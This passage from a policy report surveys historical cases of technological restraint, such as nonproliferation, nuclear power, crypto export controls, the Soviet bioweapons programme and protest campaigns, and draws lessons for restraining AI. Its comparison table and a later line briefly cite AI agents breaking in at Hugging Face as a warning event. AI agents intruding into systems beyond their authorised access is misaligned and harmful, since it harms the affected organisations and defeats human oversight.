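and takes about 80 days to make the six kilograms that went into the Nagasaki bomb. A country that controls its supply of these materials controls its route to a bomb, even if every physics student knows how the weapon works.

Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors measure the material a country declares and install cameras and seals to check that none has gone missing. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme alongside the sites they visited, and many countries have since agreed to broader inspections as a result.

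Export controls restrict the sale of nuclear equipment. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the main supplier countries then agreed on common rules for what they would sell. Smugglers evaded those rules, including the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who sold centrifuge technology for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

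Security guarantees reduce a country's need for its own nuclear weapons, as American promises to defend West Germany and Japan did. South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection, and the United States used the influence this gave it to make them abandon secret weapons programmes.

### Countries that gave up, and countries that didn't

Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb in the 1960s. Argentina and Brazil, which had been rivals, opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet weapons on their territory to Russia, and Libya surrendered its equipment in 2003.

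Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. This shows that a poor and isolated government can build nuclear weapons if it is willing to endure sanctions. But a 1994 agreement with the United States had stopped North Korea from making plutonium for about eight years, so diplomacy delayed even its program.

Some governments that gave up weapons have had reason to regret it. Russia invaded Ukraine despite promising in 1994 to respect its borders. Rebels backed by Western air power overthrew Libya's ruler in 2011. Leaders now considering disarmament can point to both examples.

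### How much the treaty caused

Most countries that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no serious plan to build a bomb, so the fact that they didn't build one is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them. South Korea and Taiwan both pursued weapons after signing, and American pressure did more to stop them than their signatures did. Cost and American protection probably explain most of why fewer countries than expected built bombs in the early years.

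The treaty probably mattered more later. Since 1970, centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper and many more countries have built the necessary industry. Japan, for example, has tonnes of separated plutonium. If effort were the only obstacle, the number of nuclear powers should have risen quickly, but only three countries have joined the six of 1970. Inspections help explain this, because a government is more willing to go without the bomb if it can check that its neighbours are doing the same. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match what the country had declared, which gave other governments years of warning.

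This is strong evidence against the idea that people always build a weapon that offers a large advantage. It also shows that bitter rivals can cooperate, since Washington and Moscow drafted the treaty together during the Cold War. However, they were mainly restraining other countries. Each kept its own arsenal, and together they built tens of thousands more weapons. Later agreements and the end of the Cold War helped reduce the world total from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

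Those agreements have since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports a Russian envoy's claim that Washington was to blame. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that they deadlocked over Iran, and that single regional disputes had also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, according to Khotcholava (2026) in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, they were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

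Blinova (2026) reported for Sputnik, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. Their agreement does not limit anyone's weapons. Still, the failure of a review conference does not release members from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the number of nuclear powers has not risen since 2006.

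### Four countries and their reactors

Nuclear power spread much further than nuclear weapons, but very unevenly. AI Impacts studied it in 2023 as another technology that some countries resisted despite its value.

| Country | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | The government announced a huge building programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate | About 70% of electricity is nuclear |
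| Italy | Voters rejected nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and again in 2011, after Fukushima | It closed all four plants by 1990 and has built none since |
| Germany | The government decided after Fukushima to close every plant | The last ones shut in April 2023 |
| United States | There was no national ban, but rules tightened and costs rose | About 20% of electricity is nuclear, and companies have started very few reactors since 1978 |

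France, the United States, Germany and Italy all had the engineers and money to build reactors, so technology alone can't explain the differences between them. French protesters had less influence than those elsewhere, partly because the government never asked for the public's approval. In the United States and Germany, local campaigns against single plants, such as one at Bodega Bay in California, grew into national movements. In 2011, 94% of voters in an Italian referendum rejected new plants, three years after Italians elected a government that wanted them.

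The accidents frightened people more than the death toll would justify. Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima. AI Impacts cites estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. It also cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants cost $3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to only $0.2 billion.

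For the United States, AI Impacts imagines replacing coal with cheaper nuclear power for a fifth of the country's 4,000 terawatt-hours a year. At a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, this would be worth

800 million megawatt-hours × $20 = $16 billion a year

and would prevent about 20,000 deaths. But the direct saving nearly disappears if nuclear power replaces natural gas, and the deaths prevented fall to about 2,000. Gas has in fact taken over much of coal's market, so the true sacrifice is smaller than the headline figure. As with geoengineering, whoever paid would also have missed out on much of the benefit, since a power company can't charge people for cleaner air.

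### Did regulation raise costs tenfold?

American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts. It attributes this to increasingly strict safety rules, especially rules that changed during construction. Korzekwa rounds the cost increase up to a factor of ten and attributes it to safety oversight. He adds that a regulator might become too strict because people will blame it for approving a plant that has an accident but give it little credit for approving one that runs safely.

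Regulation surely raised costs, since tearing out finished work to meet a new rule is expensive. But the tenfold figure compares two periods, and much else changed between them. Reactors became larger and more complicated. American utilities ordered many different designs, so builders had fewer chances to apply what they had learned. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected after 1973, and some utilities slowed construction because they no longer needed the power so soon.

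South Korea, which also has safety regulators, builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Some of that gap comes from lower wages and long practice with standard designs, so changing American rules to match South Korea's would cut costs by less than a factor of four.

France had a government that supported nuclear power and a single state-controlled utility, but its costs also rose after 1970, though more gradually. Its newest reactor, Flamanville 3, began supplying electricity in December 2024, twelve years late. *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls it a "financial and policy disaster". *French Lessons* (2025), also from ITIF, gives reasons for America's present difficulties that have little to do with safety rules: utilities dislike risk, long-term electricity markets are unpredictable, and those markets underpay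 for reliable supply.

### Fewer plants, less learning

Korzekwa argues more persuasively that if people stop building a technology, they also stop learning how to make it more cheaply, so it stays expensive. The cost of making something usually falls each time the total number made doubles, as it did with solar panels and early reactors.

Suppose that each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost of a reactor by 10%, and that an industry with 50 reactors would have gone on to build 400. Those three doublings would have cut the cost to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of the original. Suppose instead that new rules raise costs by half and the industry stops at 100 reactors. After one doubling, the cost is 1.5 × 0.9, or 135% of the original. Reactors are then 85% more expensive than they would have been without the rules, although the rules themselves added only 50%, and opponents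 can truthfully say that nuclear power costs too much.

The figures are invented, and actual costs did not follow such a neat curve. In France and the United States, costs kept rising after 1970 while companies were still building dozens of reactors, so something outweighed the effect of learning. But Flamanville fits the argument. When work began there in 2007, France had not started a reactor for well over a decade, and many of the people who knew how to build one had retired.

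### Prevented, delayed or merely expensive

These cases are easy to lump together as victories over inevitability, but they differ in what people gave up and why.

| Outcome | Weapons | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented so far | Swedish, South Korean and Taiwanese bombs | New plants in Italy |
| Built, then given up | South African bombs | German plants |
| Delayed | The North Korean bomb | Many American plants |
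| Held back mainly by cost | Bombs in poor countries without a powerful enemy | Plants in countries with cheap gas or small electricity grids |

Only the first three rows are evidence that restraint can work. The German bomb fits none of them, because nobody in Germany decided against a weapon they understood and could afford. American power plants are the hardest to classify. Some would have opened decades ago under steadier rules, while others would have failed to compete with gas anyway, and nobody can reliably tell how many belong in each group.

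Italy's referendums show that a democracy can reject a useful technology for decades. That is a narrower claim than the one AI Impacts draws from its study, that technological development "is not inevitable". Reactors already existed when Italy refused to use them, and neighbouring France was improving them, so the referendums don't show that anyone could have prevented the invention of reactors. The bomb was built within seven years of the discovery of fission, and governments have since managed to limit who has it.

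### The revival

Technology companies are now among the main backers of new American reactors, because they need electricity for the data centres that run AI. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment think tank note that nuclear power has been through similar periods of optimism since the 1950s. President Trump issued executive orders in spring 2025 to speed up the industry, and the federal government has since provided $17.5 billion in financing, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026). France plans at least six large reactors, and Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

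So some of the restraint of the past fifty years was a delay that ended when the technology became more attractive, though restraint may persist in some places. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could still obstruct the American plans, because the towns that host the plants would bear the risks and gain little money directly. Similar local objections stopped the plant at Bodega Bay in the 1960s, before the United States had suffered a major reactor accident.

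## Restrictions that failed: encryption and Soviet germ weapons

Plutonium and weapons-grade uranium are hard to make, which helped governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Other restrictions have failed, and leaving them out would make restraint look easier than it is. In the 1990s the American government tried to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, and largely gave up within a decade. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning germ weapons in 1972 while secretly expanding its own programme.

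### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but the government classed nearly all of it as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the State Department generally licensed commercial encryption only if its keys were 40 bits long. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences.

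In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed how little protection short keys gave. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^20 years |

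The 40-bit limit therefore left exported products easy for the NSA to read, but this helped only if people abroad had no stronger encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer use encryption that no government was known to be able to break. He hurried to release it because a Senate bill called on communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. People posted PGP on American computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries.

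Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years for exporting a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP already in circulation.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that police with legal authority could still listen in. Clipper became an approved federal standard in February 1994, according to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a course page from MIT. Use was voluntary, but the government hoped to make Clipper dominant by buying large numbers of Clipper phones and restricting exports of the alternatives.

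The economist Robin Hanson doubted that wiretaps were worth saving. Hanson (1994), in *Can Wiretaps Remain Cost Effective?*, estimated that police and spy agencies spent about $80 million a year on them. If they would willingly have paid *m* times as much, then

yearly benefit of wiretaps = (*m* − 1) × $80 million

With *m* at 6, the benefit is $400 million, and a 0.25 percent rise in the country's phone bills would cancel it. Hanson thought even 6 was too high, because police could use informants or hidden microphones instead. The value of *m* would have to be about 17 to reach the $1.2 billion he derived from the FBI's claims.

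His method assumes that police budgets are roughly the right size, which he admitted was not exactly true. He thought the government might be able to preserve wiretaps but that doing so would waste money, which is a different objection from saying that nobody can stop encryption.

Clipper failed quickly. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government a working key. Few private customers wanted a phone whose keys the government held. Officials then proposed that certified outside organisations hold the keys, but New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* reports that by 1997 there was overwhelming evidence against any such scheme.

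### Why the export controls collapsed

Software companies had more influence over the government than Zimmermann did. Foreign firms were already selling strong encryption, and American companies said it was impractical to make one product for the US market and a weaker one for export. Hanson cites an industry estimate that the export controls threatened $3–5 billion a year in foreign sales by 1997. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the industry's warnings about lost growth finally ended the government's plan to have access to keys.

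Daniel Bernstein also challenged the controls on constitutional free speech grounds. He was a graduate student when he sued for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal court in California ruled that source code was speech and that the government could not require a licence before he published it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case.

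Another programmer, Philip Karn, had permission to export a book of encryption code but not a diskette of the same code. The distinction made some sense, because a diskette saves a foreign user a lot of typing. But it could not last long, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of PGP's code and turned it back into working software.

The government relaxed its export rules in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the maker promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The following month, officials told Bernstein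 he could post his code online. The courts had added to the pressure on the government but had not finally struck down its rules.

Other governments had been willing to help. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms exports, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Nine months later, the Clinton administration announced that it would let American companies sell much stronger products. The Americans abandoned their policy while an international agreement, though a loose one, was in place, so a lack of foreign cooperation, which a coordination pessimist might blame, does not fully explain the policy's collapse.

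The controls probably delayed the spread of encryption among ordinary people, who mostly use whatever comes with their phone or browser. Hanson observed in 1994 that the push for Clipper had held back the whole market for private phones. But a terrorist or foreign spy could download PGP, so the controls caused the longest delay for people the government had little reason to watch.

### What the Extropians took from the fight

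Many of the people fighting these controls belonged to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list that Tim May, a retired Intel physicist, helped start in 1992. That November he told the Extropians, in *The Cypherpunks List* (May, 1992), that the new list had about a hundred members, including several Extropians. Hal Finney, who belonged to both groups, had helped write a program that forwarded email anonymously. *a double feature on the extropians* names Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, three designers of early digital money, as prominent Extropians alongside Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson. While revising his article on wiretaps, Hanson asked the Cypherpunks for cost estimates in *Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates* (Hanson, 1994).

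In November 1993, May sent the Extropians a manifesto he had written five years earlier. *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1993) predicted that within ten years faster computers would make anonymous, encrypted dealings "essentially unstoppable". May told the Extropians that a government could stop them only by inspecting data on demand, banning unapproved encryption and ending the internet as people knew it. He did not think the United States would go that far. He called the coming shift a "crypto phase change", a term he preferred to "Singularity".

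May was right that strong encryption would spread, but he also expected governments to lose nearly all their ability to tax, which has not happened. Most people still have an employer, a bank or a house that the tax authorities can find. Governments can still control much of what people do with a technology after losing control of the technology itself.

The fight over encryption must have made a strong impression on people who read both lists. They had watched the world's most powerful government try to restrict software and lose, and some of them had helped to beat it. The Extropians who hoped to write an AI expected it to be software too. The experience influenced Yudkowsky's tactics. He published his plan to build AI in January 2000, the same month as the new export rules, and it included anonymous programmers using PGP and copies of the project's work in several countries.

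It is harder to show that the fight created the belief that technology is unstoppable. May held that belief in 1988, before PGP or Clipper existed, and many Extropians distrusted governments anyway. The victory probably made them more confident in views they already held.

Wei Dai, who was on the winning side of the fight over encryption, did not conclude that restraint was hopeless everywhere. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he recalls that he began writing a free library of encryption software soon after reading a Vinge novel about a hostile superintelligence, because he hoped better security would protect people from one. He later decided that encryption was an exception, because attackers seemed to have the advantage in every other kind of security. Dai says on his LessWrong profile that he was the first to argue, in a 2004 post, for pausing AI because making it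 safe is technically difficult.

### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it would end its germ weapons programme, and it destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. It kept its nuclear weapons, which were its main means of deterring an attack.

Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a worldwide treaty banning germ weapons. Its draft prohibited research on them and provided for inspections. The Americans and Soviets removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to Congress by a historian of the programme (Leitenberg, 2014). The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promised not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but nobody was responsible for checking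 that they complied.

The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work, alongside the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they ran 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year if war with the United States seemed likely. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of a history that Leitenberg co-wrote, puts the staff at 65,000.

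Joy had argued that a country that develops such weapons makes it easier for its enemies to copy them, and the Soviet case supports him. After the Second World War, Soviet scientists learned that germs could spread as a fine mist from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme. They also apparently copied American designs for small germ bombs from reports that the Pentagon had carelessly made public. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969, so the Americans stopped too late to keep those ideas from the Soviets.

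### How the programme came to light

The first serious sign of the Soviet germ weapons program was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. The germs had leaked from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it to them.

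Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the germ weapons program existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the same military officials in charge. That September Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out talks on the details until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody abroad could say whether the offensive work had stopped.

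### Did the treaty make things worse?

In July 2000 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, forwarded to the Extropians *Wait a Nano-Second* (Reynolds and Kopel 2000), which used the Soviet programme against Joy. The article argued that the treaty had backfired, because once the Americans were out of the race, the Soviets could hope for a decisive advantage and so spent far more on germ weapons than before. Reynolds and Kopel thought a ban on nanotechnology would give terrorists the same incentive.

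The Soviet expansion did begin after the American renunciation, but the Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one, so American restraint did not cause it to begin. Biologists were also learning to alter genes in the early 1970s, which would have tempted the Soviet army with or without a treaty. The advantage was also far from decisive, since Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, though they did threaten Europe and China.

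The treaty achieved something despite the cheating. The United States and Britain did not restart their programmes, and almost every country has since joined. The Soviet Union had to hide its weapons, so it could not openly threaten anyone with them. When Pasechnik defected, Western governments could demand that Moscow keep a promise it had already made. American and European aid later helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and outsiders gained access to them. Leitenberg reports that virtually no weapons or expertise seem to have spread from the programme to other countries, although this was a serious danger when its scientists lost their jobs.

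### A ban on bombs from balloons

Countries can also abandon a restriction without breaking it. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they signed a declaration, reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), agreeing not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. The Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty register, records in its entry *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* that France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia ratified it. They gave up little, because nobody could yet steer a balloon well enough to bomb a target reliably.

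The ban expired in September 1905. By then airships and aeroplanes were improving, and the great powers had become much more cautious about renewing it, according to *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Of those powers, only Britain and the United States ratified the 1907 declaration. Italy did not, and in 1911 an Italian pilot in Libya dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane. The declaration was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force.

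### Demand, concealment and suspicion

Strong demand helped defeat the controls on encryption and the 1899 ban on aerial bombing. Companies wanted to sell secure software, and armies wanted aircraft that could drop bombs. The bombing ban suggests that countries can easily agree to restrict a technology before it works, but that the restriction may not survive the first useful version. A permanent ban would have been harder to abandon, because governments would have had to withdraw from it instead of letting it expire.

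Concealment mattered more for germ weapons than for encryption, and the Soviet programme showed that even a large forbidden project can be hard to detect. Unlike a copy of PGP, which takes up almost no space and costs almost nothing, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. It still stayed mostly secret for well over a decade, because a plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines and because Soviet citizens could not easily talk to foreigners.

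Inspections might have helped, though germs are harder to track than plutonium because a tiny sample can grow into a large stock. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw strong signs of weapons work despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. But they were guided by information from Pasechnik, and inspectors without a defector's help might have gone to the wrong buildings. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the treaty, arguing that inspections would miss violators while exposing the secrets of honest companies.

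Without inspectors, the Soviets could not check on the Americans either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed the American renunciation. American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. Until 1971 they used a double agent to tell the Soviets, falsely, that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false messages had not affected the decision to cheat.

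## What the historical cases imply for AI

None of these technologies is much like AI as a whole, but AI shares something with most of them. The chips used to train it are hard to make, like plutonium, while a finished model is a file that people can copy, as they copied PGP. In separate 2023 studies, AI Impacts looked for lessons in geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, and Charlie Harrison, then on a summer research programme about existential risk, looked for them in technologies that people had protested against.

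### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see how many catch the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect the volunteers, which gives an answer sooner and requires far fewer people.

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days in early 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, by which time the virus had killed about 320,000 Americans. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that early challenge trials would have made vaccines available one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, that equals 72,000 to 576,000 deaths. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives a higher estimate of the loss, at 100,000 to a million lives and $1–10 trillion.

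According to Korzekwa, nobody ran a challenge trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. He attributes this to ethical objections, which hospital and university review boards enforce. Like nuclear regulators, these boards get more blame for approving something harmful than for holding back something useful. Opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

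The estimates of lives lost may be too high. Regulators would still have wanted large trials to find rare side effects, and testing a vaccine on young, healthy volunteers reveals little about how it protects the elderly. Researchers eventually infected volunteers with Covid, and Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* reports that some sceptics thought those studies unnecessary. Challenge trials were also never forbidden. Korzekwa notes at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018, and *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development* (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023) reviews what such trials have contributed to vaccines.

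Korzekwa also doubts that the drug companies were strongly tempted. Pfizer and Moderna could have sold about as many doses two months later, so most of the benefit of speed would have gone to the public. He has the same doubt about geoengineering and nuclear power. All three cases show that people will forgo an enormous public benefit, which is different from a company giving up its own profits.

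This matters a great deal for AI because investors expect to capture its value. In 2023 Korzekwa pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Korzekwa's most confident lesson for AI is that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. For example, an executive who proposed building a nuclear reactor without following the safety rules would ruin their career. But he saw reasons to expect norms to work less well for AI. Scientists have the most influence over a technology in its early stages, and AI is already far enough along that thousands of people have built careers in it. Norms also differ between countries, as they do between France and Italy on nuclear reactors.

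### Harrison's study of protest

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) replies to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had argued that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan shut out foreign technology for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in.

Harrison answered that such examples leave room for a long delay, and that even a short delay might be vital for AI. He also thought general-purpose technologies were the wrong comparison, because how easily people can restrain a technology depends on who is developing it and why. Individual tinkerers developed the telephone and the petrol engine, while a handful of very large companies are developing frontier AI during a rivalry between the United States and China. He therefore looked for technologies with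 similar commercial and strategic pressures behind them.

He is right about who builds AI, but Suleyman's comparison still helps us judge demand. When a technology helps almost every industry, more customers would resent a ban, and a country that chooses to go without it has more to lose.

For each case Harrison estimated how much the protests had mattered:

influence = P(outcome, with protests) − P(outcome, without protests)

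| Outcome | Estimated influence of protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard's SCoPEx balloon experiment stops | 30–60 points |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified (GM) crops | 30–50 points |
| Ronald Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 points |
| Germany closes its reactors | 10–30 points |
| British scientists cancel the SPICE balloon test | 10–30 points |
| Countries ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 points |
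| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 points |
| Sweden gives up its plans for a bomb | 1–15 points |

Harrison's estimates are informed guesses. He spent only two to four hours on each case and disclosed that he had joined AI protests. A commenter, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that Harrison's original measure exaggerated the protests' influence by treating each outcome as certain once they had happened. Harrison then changed the definition.

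Harrison noted that the cancelled geoengineering experiments belonged to universities, which are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies with billions already invested. On this reasoning, the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when he thought universities still dominated the research.

His best example of protesters beating companies is GM crops. European opinion turned against them between 1996 and 1999 without any disaster to prompt it and despite hard lobbying by the industry. Europe now grows about 0.05% of the world's GM crops. But European farmers could plant ordinary seed instead, so Europe gave up fairly little by abstaining.

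Giving up CFCs, the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, was even cheaper. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987, two years after scientists discovered the ozone hole. Harrison cites figures suggesting that the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion, even if it had acted alone. The chemical company DuPont also expected to profit from substitutes, but Harrison acknowledges that frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

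One of his reasons for optimism is now out of date. He thought the AI labs had far less money for lobbying than the oil companies, partly because Anthropic was worth only about $5 billion. Anthropic's value has since risen more than 190-fold.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the technologies in both studies and in the preceding sections, except fossil fuels. "Suppliers" means those who could carry out the activity or provide something essential to it.

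| Technology | Stage at restraint | Who could capture the value | Visibility | Suppliers | Verification | Warning event | Substitute | Duration and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Early research | Scientists, later drug companies | Low | Many laboratories | Mostly trust | None | Weakened bacteria | Seven-month halt, then looser and looser rules |
| Edited embryos | Before clinical use | Clinics and startups | Low | Thousands of laboratories | Weak | Births in 2018 and 2019 | Embryo testing | Held since 2015, with one known breach |
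| Mirror life | Before it exists | Almost nobody | Low | Few laboratories | Little so far | None | Mirror molecules | Held since 2024 |
| Geoengineering | Before large tests | Mostly the whole world | High at full scale | Many countries | Easy at full scale | None | Cutting emissions | No large-scale use yet |
| Challenge trials | Established method | Mostly the public | High | Many hospitals | Ethics boards | Tuskegee | Ordinary trials | Rare for decades, but legal |
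| GM crops in Europe | On the market | Seed companies | High | Few companies | Crop tests | None | Ordinary seed | Very little grown since 1999 |
| CFCs | In wide use | Chemical companies | Moderate | Few companies | Trade and production records | Ozone hole | Other chemicals | Lasting worldwide cuts |
| Nuclear power | In wide use | Utilities, in part | High | Few builders | Easy | Chernobyl and Fukushima | Coal and gas | Decades, in some countries |
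| Nuclear weapons | After first use | Governments | High for bomb material | Few exporters | Inspectors | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | An ally's protection | Nine owners, none new since 2006 |
| Germ weapons | In military programmes | Armies | Low | Several governments | None | None before the treaty | Nuclear weapons | In force since 1975, with massive Soviet cheating |
| Encryption exports | On the market | Software companies | Very low | Anyone with a computer | Almost impossible | None | Foreign products | Largely abandoned by 2000 |
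| Bombing from the air | Before it worked | Armies | High | Any large army | Easy | None | Artillery | Lapsed in 1905 |
| AI | On the market and improving | Companies and governments | High for large training runs, low for copied models | One main maker of advanced chips, several laboratories | Possible but barely tried | Agents' break-in at Hugging Face | None at the frontier | Weeks so far |

The easiest technologies to restrain were those that nobody badly needed yet or that had a good alternative, and AI fits neither description. When companies or governments wanted a technology for themselves, restraint seems to have been easier if the technology was visible and required scarce materials. Those two traits are the main difference between nuclear weapons, which spread slowly, and encryption, which spread freely. But bombing from the air was highly visible, and that did not preserve the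 ban once governments no longer wanted it.

Twelve cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not a random sample. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked specifically for cases where people gave up a valuable technology because of harm it might do to others. Its researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. That is a sensible way to learn whether restraint ever works, but it can't show how often. If researchers look only for successes and find ten, there could have been ten failures or a thousand. This report also selected cases by outcome, including encryption and germ weapons because restrictions on them failed.

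One of Harrison's readers pointed out that hindsight creates the opposite bias, because a defeated technology can later look as if it was doomed anyway. Sometimes it was doomed. AI Impacts lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible case of resisted temptation, but Harrison attributes the end of the American programme mainly to rising costs, weak commercial prospects and a fading political rationale. A fair estimate of how often restraint works would require a list of attempts compiled before anyone knew how they ended.

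### When one breach is too many

Another problem with the comparison, Korzekwa argued, is that the danger from most past technologies grew with the amount people built, whereas a single AI system might threaten the whole world. Someone worried about nuclear waste, for example, would consider two power stations about twice as bad as one. If one AI system could do that much harm, even rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would be inadequate, in his view.

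Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is a good result compared with the 15 or 20 that Kennedy feared. But if one owner were enough to cause the catastrophe, restraint would have failed in 1945. Michael Dello, another of Harrison's readers, observed that people had used nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, CFCs and GM crops before they refused them. They might not get the chance to learn from using a sufficiently dangerous AI.

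This standard applies to a ban that must last forever. If a campaigner wants ten years to solve a technical problem, a breach in the eleventh year is not a failure. The standard also matters less if smaller accidents come first, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

### Chips, data centres and copies

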